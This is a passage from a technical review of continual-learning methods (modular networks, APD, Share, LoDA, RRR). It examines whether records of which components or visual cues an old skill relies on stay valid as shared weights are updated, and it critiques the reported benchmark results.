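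One comparison shows how little such scores reveal about the layers. On MNIST with a fixed set of components, replay gave 96.5%, EWC gave 96.7%, and plain further training with no protection for old tasks gave 96.5%. Of the three, only EWC directly penalises movement in the layers, so the layers could have moved by quite different amounts, and the accuracy would not tell anyone. (Protection did matter for the birds, where plain training scored 74.5% and replay 80.6%.)

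Sampling noise also hides small changes in old skills. A CIFAR task has 500 test images, so a single score of 77.6% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, or nine images.

A data set in the paper's appendix would have been well suited to testing whether updates change which cues a skill relies on. Its images show an object with one of three shapes and one of four colours, in one of four quadrants, which makes 48 classes. Mendez and Eaton split these at random into 16 tasks of three classes each. In about 15% of such tasks, or two or three of the 16, no two of the three classes share a colour or a quadrant, so either cue alone is enough for a perfect score. A later update could switch one of these skills from colour to position without lowering its test score. Recolouring the objects without moving them would reveal the switch. The published results for this data set are average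 accuracies of 90.9% for a fixed set of components with replay and 89.4% for frozen ones.

### The component for line thickness

Mendez and Eaton ran a separate experiment, with outputs they could look at, to see whether the components were self-contained functions. Each of the ten tasks was to reproduce one picture of a handwritten "4". The network predicted a pixel's brightness from its coordinates, so running it over all the coordinates drew the digit. The tasks shared input and output transformations and differed only in how they composed the four components.

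They then varied the coefficient on one component at one depth and redrew the digit. The more heavily the network used this component, the thinner the strokes became. At the earliest depths the digit eventually vanished, and at the deepest it only became slightly sharper. The effect was consistent across the two tasks shown. Another component shortened the left side of the "4" and lengthened the right. The remaining two changed how sharp or smooth the digit was, and one of them also rotated it. Components from the jointly trained baseline had no consistent effects.

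This is better evidence than a name based on where a component is active, because the experimenters intervened on the component and observed the result. But it covers only one moment, and only the last two tasks the network was trained on. The paper explains that the baseline had forgotten its earlier tasks so badly that its drawings of them made no sense. That is a fair reason for the choice when comparing two methods, but it leaves out the first eight tasks, whose compositions had been through the most updates. Both drawings probably came from the finished network. If so, the ninth task's drawing shows an older composition running on layers adapted for the tenth, but there is no drawing from before those updates to compare it with.

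Checking whether the label held earlier would require a saved copy of the layers after each task. Because the first four tasks are learned together, there are seven such checkpoints, and redrawing every known task at each one gives 4 + 5 + … + 10 = 49 pairs of task and checkpoint. The published drawings cover two of these pairs. Measuring the effect instead of judging it by eye would also help, for example by recording how much the stroke width falls for each increase in the coefficient.

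Even then, a changed result could come from the component itself or from the other layers, because a component's effect at the first depth passes through three more depths before it reaches the picture. Putting the saved copy of the component back into the current network would help to tell which. If the component makes strokes thinner again, it had changed, and if it doesn't, the change is probably in the layers around it. Raising one coefficient also lowers the share of the others unless the experimenter lifts the rule that they sum to one, so a change in the other components could also alter the picture.

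Such a sweep covers only the layers as they are when it is run. For the label to hold later, someone has to repeat the drawings after every adaptation pass or stop adapting the layers.

For the paper's main experiments, Mendez and Eaton instead removed one component at a time and counted a task as using it if accuracy fell by more than 5% in relative terms. With four components and replay, an average of 6.4 of the ten MNIST tasks used the most widely used component, and 3.0 used the least widely used. On CIFAR the figures were 18.9 and 5.7 out of 20, so an update to the most widely used CIFAR component puts the records of nearly every skill in doubt. They report this removal test only for finished networks. Repeating it after each task would have been easy and would have shown whether old skills kept depending on the same components, though not whether those components still did the same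 job.

The researchers write that they "currently lack a proper metric" for how compositional the learned structures are. In their 2022 survey, Mendez and Eaton describe one attempt, which scores how well combinations of simple parts can approximate a model's output. This score had only a small correlation with generalisation. Such a metric would not settle the question about line thickness, because a network could get the same score at two checkpoints with different parts at each.

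### Freezing the layers

The frozen version of the learner only assimilates. Its components are fixed after the first four tasks, so an old skill keeps the same layers and coefficients and continues to compute the same function. This makes the frozen version a useful control. If an inspector found a change in what an old skill relies on in the adapted network, running the same inspection on the frozen network would show how much of that apparent change comes from noise in the inspection.

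Without new components, the frozen learner's accuracy was 84.1% on MNIST and 48.8% on CIFAR, about 12 and 10 points below the versions adapted with replay. When it could add components, it reached 99.1% and 78.4%, slightly beating the adapted learner on both. Mendez and Eaton attribute its lead on MNIST and Fashion to the far larger number of components it added. The learner starts with four components and can add one for each later task, up to a maximum of ten on MNIST. The frozen version reached ten in every run, while the adapted version averaged 5.2.

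The number of extra components that freezing required varied by dataset. On CIFAR, the frozen and adapted versions both ended with 19.1 components out of a possible 20, so adaptation saved none. For birds and alphabets, the difference was less than one component. How many components freezing adds seems to depend on whether adaptation would have let new tasks share the old layers. In the adapted CIFAR network, most of the later additions mattered to only one task, so an inspector who describes one of them explains only one skill.

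A more flexible composition reduces the need for new components. When a small gating network set the coefficients for each input, four frozen components scored 77.2% on CIFAR, compared with 75.9% for four adapted with replay. On MNIST, freezing still lowered the score by about three points. The gating network complicates the records, though, because the composition is no longer a short list of numbers and has to be inspected separately. It also needs plenty of data, and none of the methods with gating could generalise on the bird dataset.

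The usual objection to freezing, made in Mendez and Eaton's survey, is that a component trained on one task with little data will be poor and will stay poor once frozen. Freezing also rules out backward transfer. On a mixed sequence of digits, clothing and birds, frozen components with expansion averaged 83.8% and adapted ones 86.5%, but the standard errors were about two points, so this is weak evidence for either side. Milder restraints have drawbacks too. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) found that anchoring an old representation during replay impaired the learning of later tasks.

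Freezing a component keeps the records of each old skill accurate, but the component's general label can still become false because it also covers later skills. For example, a later composition can place the frozen line-thickness layer at a depth where it erases the digit, or feed it activations it has never received.

A learner that keeps adapting its shared layers can save a copy of each version, which takes little storage. *MoRe* (2026), which presents a framework that reuses, aligns or expands modules as data arrive, recommends transparency and versioning of module libraries to guard against drift and entrenched bias. In the MNIST networks, one version of the four shared layers has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 weights, excluding any bias terms, and seven versions would have covered the whole sequence. Saved versions would not stop the current skill from departing from its old record, but they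 would let someone rerun the old skill and measure the difference.

### When no composition is stored

All of this assumes that the learner keeps a composition for someone to record. Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, describe a network that works out its composition afresh for each use. Each layer contains one or more subnetworks with shared weights W, and a gain for every output unit of every subnetwork:

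h_i = Σ_k Γ_i⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊙ (W_i⁽ᵏ⁾ φ(h_{i−1}))

Here φ is the activation function and ⊙ is unit-by-unit multiplication. The formula leaves out a noise term. The gains Γ are the composition. A gain of zero silences a unit, and a gain of 0.4 weakens it.

To set the gains, the method takes a small set of labelled examples, called the support set, and works backwards from the correct labels to a target activation for each unit. Each gain then has a closed form:

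γ = sign(b) · max(|b| − α, 0) / a

where a is the unit's average squared response over the support set, b is the average product of that response and whatever part of the target the other subnetworks leave unexplained, and α is a threshold that pushes weak gains to zero. In each training epoch the method infers the gains and then updates the shared weights on separate examples. The weights freeze only after the last task. To use any skill after that, old or new, the network infers its gains again from labelled examples, up to 64 per class in the reported settings.

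On MNIST digit pairs seen in training, this method reached an average accuracy of 0.978, against 0.456 for EWC and 0.301 for ordinary training. It reached 0.956 on new pairings of familiar digits. The other methods have no gains to refit, so part of the lead may come from the labelled examples of old tasks that this method receives at test time. Njupoun and colleagues list a single random seed. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have one subnetwork per layer, so the gains there rescale units and do not choose among subnetworks.

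A record of a composition in this system has to include the gains, the support set they were computed from, and the version of the weights used. Without the last two, comparing gains across dates can mislead. If training doubles a unit's incoming weights while its target stays the same, b doubles and a quadruples. With one subnetwork and a negligible α, the new gain is half the old one, so the product of gain and weights is unchanged. The method has automatically re-described the same skill, but a list of gains would make it look like the skill had changed a lot. Applying the old gains to the new weights would be worse, because the result would be a skill that the system never runs.

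The support set can also determine which cue a skill uses. Suppose a layer has two subnetworks, as in the CIFAR-100 experiments, and one responds to a cat's ears while the other responds to the sofa. If the ears and sofa always occur together in the support set, both subnetworks may give identical responses at some unit. With both gains starting at zero and b above α, the first gain to be updated becomes (b − α)/a. For the other subnetwork, b is then exactly α, so its gain is zero. The order of the updates therefore determines whether the skill relies on the ears or the sofa. Support examples that separate the two cues would break the tie, so the decorrelated images belong in the support set as well as in the test.

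Some evidence suggests that the inferred gains are meaningful when the weights are fixed. On MNIST, Njupoun and colleagues found that gains were nearly identical for tasks with the same two digits and had almost no similarity for tasks with no digits in common. They compared final gains, so the comparison doesn't show whether a task's gains, or the functions they produce, stayed the same while the weights were still changing.

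Other learners also choose their compositions at the moment of use. The survey by Mendez and Eaton describes a method in which each module estimates how familiar an input is, and the network uses the module with the highest estimate. The network can then malfunction on an old task because it picks a newer module that was never trained on that task's data. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Sun and Duncker, 2025) describes a recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step) whose composition changes even within a single trial. A separate model infers which phase of the task is under way, such as seeing a stimulus or responding to it, and weights the network's low-rank components according to that inference. A composition record for one of these skills would have to show how the composition changes over time. It would also need to include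 the version of the inferring model, because updating that model can change which components the skill uses even when none of the recurrent network's weights change.

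## APD and Share: learners that rewrite old coefficients

ELLA as first published and the modular networks leave an old skill's recipe alone when the shared components change, so the skill changes too. Some later learners instead rewrite the old recipes to cancel the effect of that change. If the cancellation were perfect, every update would re-describe the old skills without changing them.

### APD: shared weights plus a remainder

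Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Order-Robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition*, build the weights for each task from two parts. In every layer of the network, task t uses

θ_t = σ ⊗ M_t + τ_t

σ is a weight matrix that all tasks share. M_t is a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each output unit, which scales that unit's shared weights for task t. τ_t is a correction specific to task t, and a penalty pushes most of its entries to zero. σ corresponds to the component, and the mask and correction together correspond to the composition.

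In the simpler version of the method, the learner trains on a new task by minimising

error on task t + λ₁‖τ_t‖₁ + λ₂‖σ − σ_old‖²

The last term keeps σ near its previous value, but σ can still move. Old masks and corrections stay fixed, so a movement Δ in the shared weights changes the weights of old task i by Δ ⊗ M_i. Yoon and colleagues call this change semantic drift. They don't define the term formally, and they penalise and plot a distance between weights, which doesn't directly measure a change in meaning.

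Their remedy is a retroactive update. When a new task arrives, the learner first works out the total weights θ*_i of every old task from the stored parts. It then trains σ together with all the masks and corrections, old ones included, to minimise

error on task t + λ₁ Σ_i ‖τ_i‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_{i<t} ‖θ*_i − (σ ⊗ M_i + τ_i)‖²

This needs no old data. The shared weights can move as far as the new task requires, provided the old corrections absorb the movement.

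The retroactive objective protects an old skill more thoroughly than replay does because it constrains the weights themselves. It would penalise the switch of cues in the two-feature ELLA example, which replay could not detect.

For a single weight, the best correction keeps the old total within λ₁/(2λ₂) of its target, whatever values the shared weight and the mask take. With the settings Yoon and colleagues list for CIFAR-100 (λ₁ of at most 0.0006 and λ₂ of 100), that is at most three millionths. Errors can build up because each new task takes its target from the latest totals rather than the original ones, but over twenty tasks they would still add up to less than 0.0001 per weight. These bounds assume that training reaches the optimum, which it may not.

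### A fixed total with a moving split

The objective barely constrains how an old skill's weights are divided between σ and τ_i. It only penalizes the size of the corrections. Suppose that three old skills need totals of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 at one position in a layer, and that all the masks are close to 1. The median, 0.4, is the shared value that keeps the corrections smallest overall. If two new tasks then need 0.8 and 1.2, the median of the five totals becomes 0.8, so the shared value moves there.

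| Old skill | Total | Before (shared + own) | After (shared + own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0 | 0.8 − 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6 |

None of the three skills has changed, but an inspector who had recorded that 40% of this weight in skill A came from common knowledge would now find 80%. Skill B needed no correction here before and now has one. These changes reflect what the new tasks needed, so an inspector would be wrong to read them as changes in A or B.

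Ablation records go out of date in the same way. Removing A's correction used to leave a weight of 0.4, and now it leaves 0.8. This matters in practice because Yoon and colleagues propose deleting τ_t to forget a task that is no longer needed, such as recognising discontinued products. They found that the remaining tasks lost no accuracy. How much of the deleted skill survives depends on how much of it the shared weights carry when τ_t is deleted, which can change with every new task.

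APD(2), a variant with an extra layer of sharing, does let old weights change. Every few tasks it sorts the corrections into groups. Where all the corrections in a group agree at some position to within a tolerance β, it replaces them with their average and stores that as a locally shared weight. For CIFAR-100, β is 0.01, more than 3,000 times the three-millionths gap above. The resulting change to the old skills is still small but real, and the next retroactive update uses the altered totals as its target. The label "shared" can also mislead here, because if a group contains only one task, its corrections trivially agree and the rule moves all of them into the shared weights.

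In an experiment with 100 handwritten-character tasks, the learner also saves time by skipping the retroactive update for old tasks whose totals have barely moved, so those small changes stay in the old skills too.

### What the retroactive updates achieved

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They divided the collection into either ten tasks of ten classes or twenty tasks of five related classes, and trained each method on five different task orders. For each task, they measured the gap between its best and worst accuracy across the orders. They reported the average and largest gaps, which the table gives in percentage points.

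| Method | Ten tasks: accuracy | Average / largest gap | Twenty tasks: accuracy | Average / largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per task | 63.75% | 0.98 / 2.23 | 61.00% | 2.31 / 3.33 |
| EWC | 53.72% | 7.06 / 15.37 | 47.78% | 9.83 / 16.87 |
| APD without retroactive updates | 59.32% | 2.43 / 4.03 | 55.75% | 3.16 / 6.80 |
| APD with retroactive updates | 59.93% | 2.12 / 3.43 | 56.76% | 3.02 / 6.20 |

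Both versions of APD did far better than EWC, but the retroactive updates added only 0.6 and 1.0 points of accuracy. The standard deviations for the APD rows range from 0.3 to 1.0 points, so the gain is suggestive at best. The order gaps fell slightly in both settings. Task order can't affect separate networks, so their gaps of 0.98 and 2.31 come from noise between runs, and most of APD's remaining gap on the twenty tasks may also be noise.

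As with the modular networks on MNIST, accuracy is nearly the same whether a learner lets old weights change or keeps them almost fixed. A small gap in accuracy between task orders also doesn't show that a skill relies on the same cues in every order.

Yoon and colleagues examined the weights in one small experiment. They trained a network with two layers of ten units on five tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two handwritten digits using an 8 × 8 crop. After each stage, they plotted every task's total weights in two dimensions. Under plain training with a penalty on movement, the totals moved away from their original positions. Under APD, they drifted slightly without retroactive updates and stayed in place with them. This supports the view that the retroactive updates preserve old tasks' total weights as intended, though a two-dimensional plot can hide movement in other directions.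 The plot also includes the shared weights, but the paper doesn't report how the split between shared and task-specific weights changed for an old skill.

Freezing σ after the first task would stop the split from moving, but it lowered accuracy from 61.30% to 58.55% in a separate comparison on the ten tasks, using networks of nearly equal size.

### LoRA, and Share's common basis

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training adds a change made from two thin matrices:

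h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has n rows and d columns, B is n × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is small. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 32, the two factors contain 49,152 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. Each task's pair of factors is called an adapter, so a model that serves hundreds of tasks needs hundreds of adapters.

Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning*, start from the hypothesis that the adapters of one pretrained model lie mostly in a common subspace of few dimensions. If so, one set of basis vectors can serve every task, and each task needs only a table of coefficients. Their learner, Share, computes

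h = W₀x + (β ε_β)(α ε_α)ᵀ x

The k columns of β are the basis vectors for B, and the k columns of α are those for A. Each task has its own k × p tables of coefficients, ε_β and ε_α. On six language tasks, Share needed 0.29 MB of storage, while separate adapters needed 81.6 MB.

Share finds its basis by singular value decomposition (SVD). Given a set of columns, SVD finds the direction that accounts for the most of their total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of the remainder, and so on. To initialise, Share applies SVD to the factors of the available adapters, even if there is only one, and keeps the top k directions.

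When data for a new task arrives, Share copies the top few basis vectors (φ of them), gives them random coefficients and trains both on the new data. If someone supplies a finished adapter instead, it skips this stage. It then merges the new task with the old ones. For the B factors, the merge goes as follows, and the A factors go through the same steps:

1. Rebuild every old factor from the current basis: B̂_i = β ε_i.
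2. Stack the rebuilt factors side by side with the new one.
3. Apply SVD to the stack and keep the top k directions as the new basis β′.
4. Recompute the coefficients of every task: ε_i′ = β′ᵀ B̂_i.

No old data and no gradient steps are necessary. After a merge, every basis vector and every old coefficient may be different.

### Why component 3 may be a different direction

Suppose an inspector labels the third column of β. After a merge, β still has a third column, but for several reasons it may no longer correspond to the one the inspector labeled.

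SVD sorts its directions by strength, so a new task that uses the fifth direction heavily can move it up to third. A vector's sign can also flip, as in ELLA. Both changes are easy to undo once someone notices them.

Rotation is harder to deal with. Take two old tasks whose factors are single columns, a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1). The SVD of this pair gives the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a uses only the first and b only the second. Now a new task arrives with the column c = (1, 2). The new basis vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each at 45° to the old ones. The merge gives a the coefficients (1.41, 1.41) and b the coefficients (0.71, −0.71). Each rebuilds to exactly the vector it was before:

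1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71) = (2, 0)

This is the same kind of rotation as in the ELLA example, but Share performs it automatically as a routine part of learning a task.

The new column in this example was large, but a small one can also turn the basis vectors substantially when two directions have nearly equal strength. Suppose the two directions account for squared lengths of 4.0 and 3.9. Adding a new column (0.3, 0.4) increases the total by only 3% but turns both basis vectors by about 41°. Anyone naming components should therefore check the singular values first. A direction is likely to stay nearly the same after a small merge if its strength is well separated from the rest. If several directions have similar strengths, a name given to one of them may no longer fit after the next task.

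### When a merge really changes a skill

When the new basis can represent the whole stack, the rebuilt factors are unchanged and the merge changes only how the old skills are expressed. If the stack spans more than k dimensions, Share discards the weakest directions, which changes the old skills' effective models by removing their components along those directions.

Suppose the learner keeps only the stronger of the two new basis vectors for the same three columns. Task a goes from (2, 0) to (1, 1), so a skill that gave the second feature no weight now weights both equally. Task b goes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). Kaushik and colleagues prove that the total squared error equals the sum of the discarded squared singular values, which is 3 here, out of a total squared length of 10.

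So the basis keeps 70% of the total, a measure known as explained variance. The paper reports that a basis with as little as 60% is effective. But the total doesn't show how the loss is spread across individual skills. Tasks a and b each lost half of their squared length, while the new task c lost only a tenth. A small old adapter that points in a direction few others share can lose nearly everything without much effect on the total. Parts lost in one merge also stay lost, because the next merge rebuilds the old factors from what remains. The theorem compares one truncation with the original adapters, so it doesn't cover the loss that accumulates over a series of truncations.

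No test data is needed to tell the two cases apart. If B̂_i and Â_i, the rebuilt factors for an old task, are the same before and after a merge, the merge only re-described the skill, and any difference means the skill itself changed. The checks at the end also compare effective models in this way. Inputs are needed only to find out how a change affects the skill's answers or the cues it relies on.

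### The GLUE results

Kaushik and colleagues tested Share with the model RoBERTa-base on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests. In training order, the tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and whether a review is positive (SST-2). CoLA scores are Matthews correlations, for which guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. STS-B scores are Pearson correlations, and the rest are accuracies.

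| After task | CoLA | MRPC | RTE | STS-B | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.00 | | | | | |
| 2 | 55.54 | 68.38 | | | | |
| 3 | 56.50 | 68.38 | 73.29 | | | |
| 4 | 56.50 | 68.38 | 73.29 | 88.91 | | |
| 5 | 56.24 | 68.38 | 73.65 | 88.91 | 91.84 | |
| 6 | 55.99 | 68.38 | 73.29 | 88.91 | 91.95 | 93.58 |
| Separate LoRA adapters | 59.56 | 86.76 | 77.61 | 90.81 | 92.53 | 93.35 |

The MRPC column shows the same score, 68.38%, after five successive stages. This may not reflect retention, because MRPC is unbalanced and a model could probably get the same score by calling every pair a paraphrase. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 408 pairs in the validation set, so 68.38% is 279 correct answers. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.75 as the average of accuracy and F1 (another measure of correctness) for always choosing the more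 common answer. If 279 of the pairs are paraphrases, that strategy has an accuracy of 0.684 and an F1 of 0.812, which average 0.748. The rounded figure would also fit 278 or 282 paraphrases, so it doesn't prove the count, but the match with Share's score is unlikely to be chance.

So Share almost certainly gave the same answer to every pair and had never learned a usable paraphrase skill. Collapses like this are a known problem on MRPC. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, on the task 625 times with different random seeds, and some runs diverged and ended close to the majority score.

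An inspector can learn almost nothing from a constant classifier's steady score. The merges could have changed the effective model a great deal, and the score would still be 68.38 as long as every pair stayed on the same side of the decision boundary. A record that the skill relied on shared words, for example, would have been wrong from the start, because the answers didn't depend on the input.

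The other steady column, STS-B, is much better evidence. Its outputs are graded ratings, so even small changes in them tend to alter the correlation. The score stayed at 88.91 through two more merges. This suggests that the skill's outputs on the test sentences hardly changed, except perhaps by a uniform shift or rescaling, which would not affect the correlation.

Most of the changes in the remaining columns are tiny. RTE has 277 validation examples, so the rise from 73.29 to 73.65 and the fall back are each equivalent to one example. Kaushik and colleagues mark the rise as backward transfer and the fall as forgetting. CoLA has 1,043 validation sentences, and one sentence changes the score by roughly a quarter of a point, so the whole range from 55.54 to 56.50 is equivalent to a net change of about four sentences.

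The paper also claims stronger backward transfer on CoLA, "improving from 56.00 to 59.81". The second figure comes from Share-full, a variant that fine-tunes the coefficients after merging, using data from earlier tasks. Without that data, CoLA finished at 55.99. Share-full also scored 86.99 on MRPC. Its extra training adjusts only the coefficients, so the shared basis could evidently support a working paraphrase skill, and the constant classifier lacked suitable coefficients for combining it.

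### Did these merges only re-describe the skills?

In the GLUE runs, k is 32 and each task has p = 8 columns of coefficients, so four tasks fill the basis exactly and truncation should become possible only with the fifth. Even then it may not have been necessary, because a new task's factor comes from two or four temporary vectors and so starts with at most that many dimensions.

Yet CoLA's score dropped at the second task, when the basis should still have had room, so a shortage of basis vectors doesn't explain the drop. One possible cause is that the published algorithm subtracts the average of the stacked columns before the SVD but then projects the original columns onto the result. It never adds the average back, so every skill loses any part of the average that lies outside the new basis. Another possibility is that the first task's factor was wider than eight columns. Kaushik and colleagues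 treat the drop as forgetting and don't trace its source. Comparing CoLA's rebuilt factors before and after the merge would have helped narrow down the cause.

A larger experiment used Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Share processed public adapters of rank 16, fifty at a time, and kept 32 basis vectors. Truncation was unavoidable because fifty adapters contribute as many as 800 columns to each stack. The researchers tracked two tasks sampled from each batch and scored the model's text by its overlap with reference answers.

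Of the two tasks from the first batch, one fell from 91.36 to 77.31 over the next ten merges, a loss that ordinary testing would catch. The other began at 76.04, dropped as low as 73.36 and finished at 75.14. Its final score is less than a point below where it began, but each merge may have removed part of the skill's weights, and it is unknown whether the skill still works in the same way. This task would be a good place to look for changes in Share that test scores don't show.

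### A stable subspace can have unstable basis vectors

Kaushik and colleagues also offer evidence that the basis stabilizes. They started from three different subsets of the GLUE tasks and measured how similar each run's basis was to a common reference during learning. By the fifth task, the similarity was above 0.95 in all three runs.

Their measure was linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing what different networks represent. For two matrices X and Y, after centring each column, it is

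CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value doesn't change if either matrix undergoes a rotation or other orthogonal transformation of its columns. That is deliberate. Two networks can hold the same information along differently oriented axes, and a comparison of networks should usually ignore the difference. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) states the same invariance and notes that CCA, an older measure, ignores any invertible linear transformation, so switching to CCA wouldn't help.

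If β′ = βR for some rotation R, the two bases span the same subspace and their CKA is 1, even though every vector may have turned. CKA therefore misses changes that matter to someone inspecting individual components. In the three-column example above, both vectors turned by 45° within the same subspace, and task a went from using one component to using two equally.

The subspace can also change somewhat at a similarity of 0.95. For bases of 32 perpendicular unit vectors, ignoring centring, CKA is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. If 31 directions stayed the same and merging replaced the last one completely, CKA would be 31/32, or about 0.97. A skill that depended mainly on the lost direction would still have changed greatly.

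The paper also measures how similar Share's intermediate bases are to its final basis, and the similarity rises over time. Some of that rise would be expected anyway, because even a sequence that never settles tends to get closer to its endpoint in its later steps.

None of this counts against the subspace hypothesis. Share only needs the space to be stable to reuse a basis for new tasks, and a high CKA is reasonable evidence for that. Checking whether the vectors are stable too would require computing the dot product of every old basis vector with every new one. If each row of that 32 × 32 table has one entry close to 1 or −1, the old components still exist and may only need renumbering. If the large values are spread across a row, that old component is now split among several new ones. The paper doesn't include this table, which would take only a moment to compute.

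Yoon et al. and Kaushik et al. both aimed to preserve performance with little storage. Neither group tested what an old skill relied on before and after an update, ran decorrelated tests, or counted how many individual answers had changed. The closest test in the Share paper plots performance against reconstruction error, but it compares the shared basis with separately trained adapters rather than with the same skill at an earlier date.

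### Separate subspaces for general and task-specific changes

*Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit how much new training changes old skills. Its method, LoDA, divides the learner's updates between two subspaces, chosen from the inputs that reach each layer. The general subspace contains the directions in which old and new inputs together are strongest. The isolated subspace contains those in which the new task's inputs are strongest relative to the old ones. LoDA fixes the A matrices to these directions and trains only the B matrices.

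Earlier methods looked for the near-null directions discussed under ELLA, where the old inputs were almost absent. He and colleagues found that on a sequence of ten image tasks, the new task's inputs were about as weak in those directions as the old ones. A learner restricted to them would disturb the old tasks very little but would also have little to learn from. Choosing directions that maximise the ratio of new-input to old-input strength avoids this problem.

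After each task, LoDA adds both updates to the network's main weights. It merges the isolated update unchanged but first rescales the general one, because that update "inevitably induces feature drift of old tasks". A closed-form solution sets the rescaling to minimise the error in the layer's outputs across all tasks. This is a compromise between old and new tasks, so unlike APD's retroactive updates, it doesn't aim to return the old skills to where they were. LoDA also doesn't keep a separate recipe for each task, so an inspector would have to save the updates before the merge to know later what each one contributed to the weights.

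*Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing* (2026) gives new tasks their own LoRA modules and estimates how similar the tasks are from attribution scores. Its separation is less strict because it encourages the modules' subspaces to be orthogonal without requiring it.

Ordinary old inputs barely activate the isolated part of a LoDA update, but that part can still change old skills because they run on the same merged weights as the new ones. In the two-feature ELLA example, a change confined to weakly activated directions reversed a skill's answers on a decorrelated test. Old test scores are therefore likely to be least informative about the isolated updates.

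## Image classifiers whose visual evidence moves: saliency studies

Ordinary image classifiers that learn new classes over time share more of their parts than any learner discussed so far. Every class uses the same backbone, the stack of layers that turns a picture into features, and the only weights specific to a class are its row in the last layer. Since there is no list of components to record, researchers usually record a saliency map, which shows which pixels drove a prediction.

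Each task here is a group of new classes. At test time the network chooses among all the classes learned so far and is not given the group a picture came from. An old class can therefore lose accuracy just because newer classes compete with it.

### Making and comparing saliency maps

Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, compared three ways of making a map. The simplest computes how much the score of the chosen class would change with a small change to each pixel. These maps look speckled, so a second method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to copies of the picture (40 in their experiments) and averages the results. The third, Grad-CAM, uses the feature maps of a late layer. Each feature map Aᵏ is a grid that shows where in the picture the layer responds to its k-th feature:

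α_k = (1/uv) Σ_ij ∂y_c / ∂Aᵏ_ij

map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k Aᵏ )

Here y_c is the score for class c, u × v is the size of the grid, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Suppose one feature responds to beaks and has a weight α of 0.8, while another responds just as strongly to foliage and has a weight of 0.3. The map then peaks on the beak. If an update swaps the two weights, the peak moves to the foliage, even though both features still respond to the same things.

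Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels by passing it back layer by layer, keeping the total roughly equal to the score. An inspector can then state what shares of the score came from the bird and the background.

An experimenter can compare two checkpoints by running both on the same picture and adding up the absolute differences between their saliency maps. Given an outline of the object, the experimenter can also use the "pointing game", which counts a hit if a map's highest point falls inside the outline. A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area shared by the object and the brightest part of the map by the total area they cover together. All three measures can miss changes. For example, the pointing game counts a hit both times if the map's peak moves from a bird's beak to its tail.

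### Remembering for the Right Reasons

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspected that networks forget partly because they stop using the evidence they first relied on. Their method, RRR, stores some pictures from each task for replay, together with the map that the network produces for each one at the time. During later tasks it makes the maps again and penalises any change:

loss = classification error + average of ‖map now − stored map‖₁

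With Grad-CAM on the network they mostly used, ResNet-18, a map is a 7 × 7 grid that takes up only 196 bytes.

They measured localisation on photographs of 200 bird species. The first task had 100 species, and each of the ten later tasks added ten more, with five training pictures per new species. The memory kept four pictures of each species from the first task and one of each later species. They added the penalty to plain replay and to TOPIC, a method that preserves the arrangement of old classes in the network's feature space.

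| Method | Accuracy on all classes so far, first task → last | Maps that hit the bird, at the end | Change in hit rate on old tasks | Correct answers whose map hits the bird, when learned → at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 67.8% → 19.8% | 54.0% | −17.4 | 80.0% → 68.9% |
| Replay with RRR | 67.8% → 23.6% | 58.5% | −15.6 | 82.1% → 70.3% |
| TOPIC | 68.6% → 26.2% | 72.7% | −0.9 | 91.0% → 88.4% |
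| TOPIC with RRR | 68.6% → 29.2% | 74.2% | −2.1 | 92.8% → 89.1% |

Forgetting explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because even a network trained on all the data together fell from 68.6% to 35.6% as species were added. RRR raised final accuracy on the birds by three to four points. With replay, it raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.1% on 100 ImageNet classes and from 38.1% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks.

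RRR did much less to keep the evidence in place. With plain replay, the hit rate on old tasks fell by 15.6 points with the penalty and 17.4 without it. With TOPIC, it fell slightly more with the penalty than without it. Under replay, the share of correct answers whose map hit the bird fell by about 11 or 12 points with or without the penalty. One likely reason is that the penalty acts on at most 500 stored pictures, while the pointing game uses test pictures that the network never trained on.

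### How stored maps could carry errors forward

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, object that RRR takes its targets from the network it is supposed to correct. If the network already relies on the background when it stores a saliency map, later training will keep it relying on the background. They call this a self-referential drift loop.

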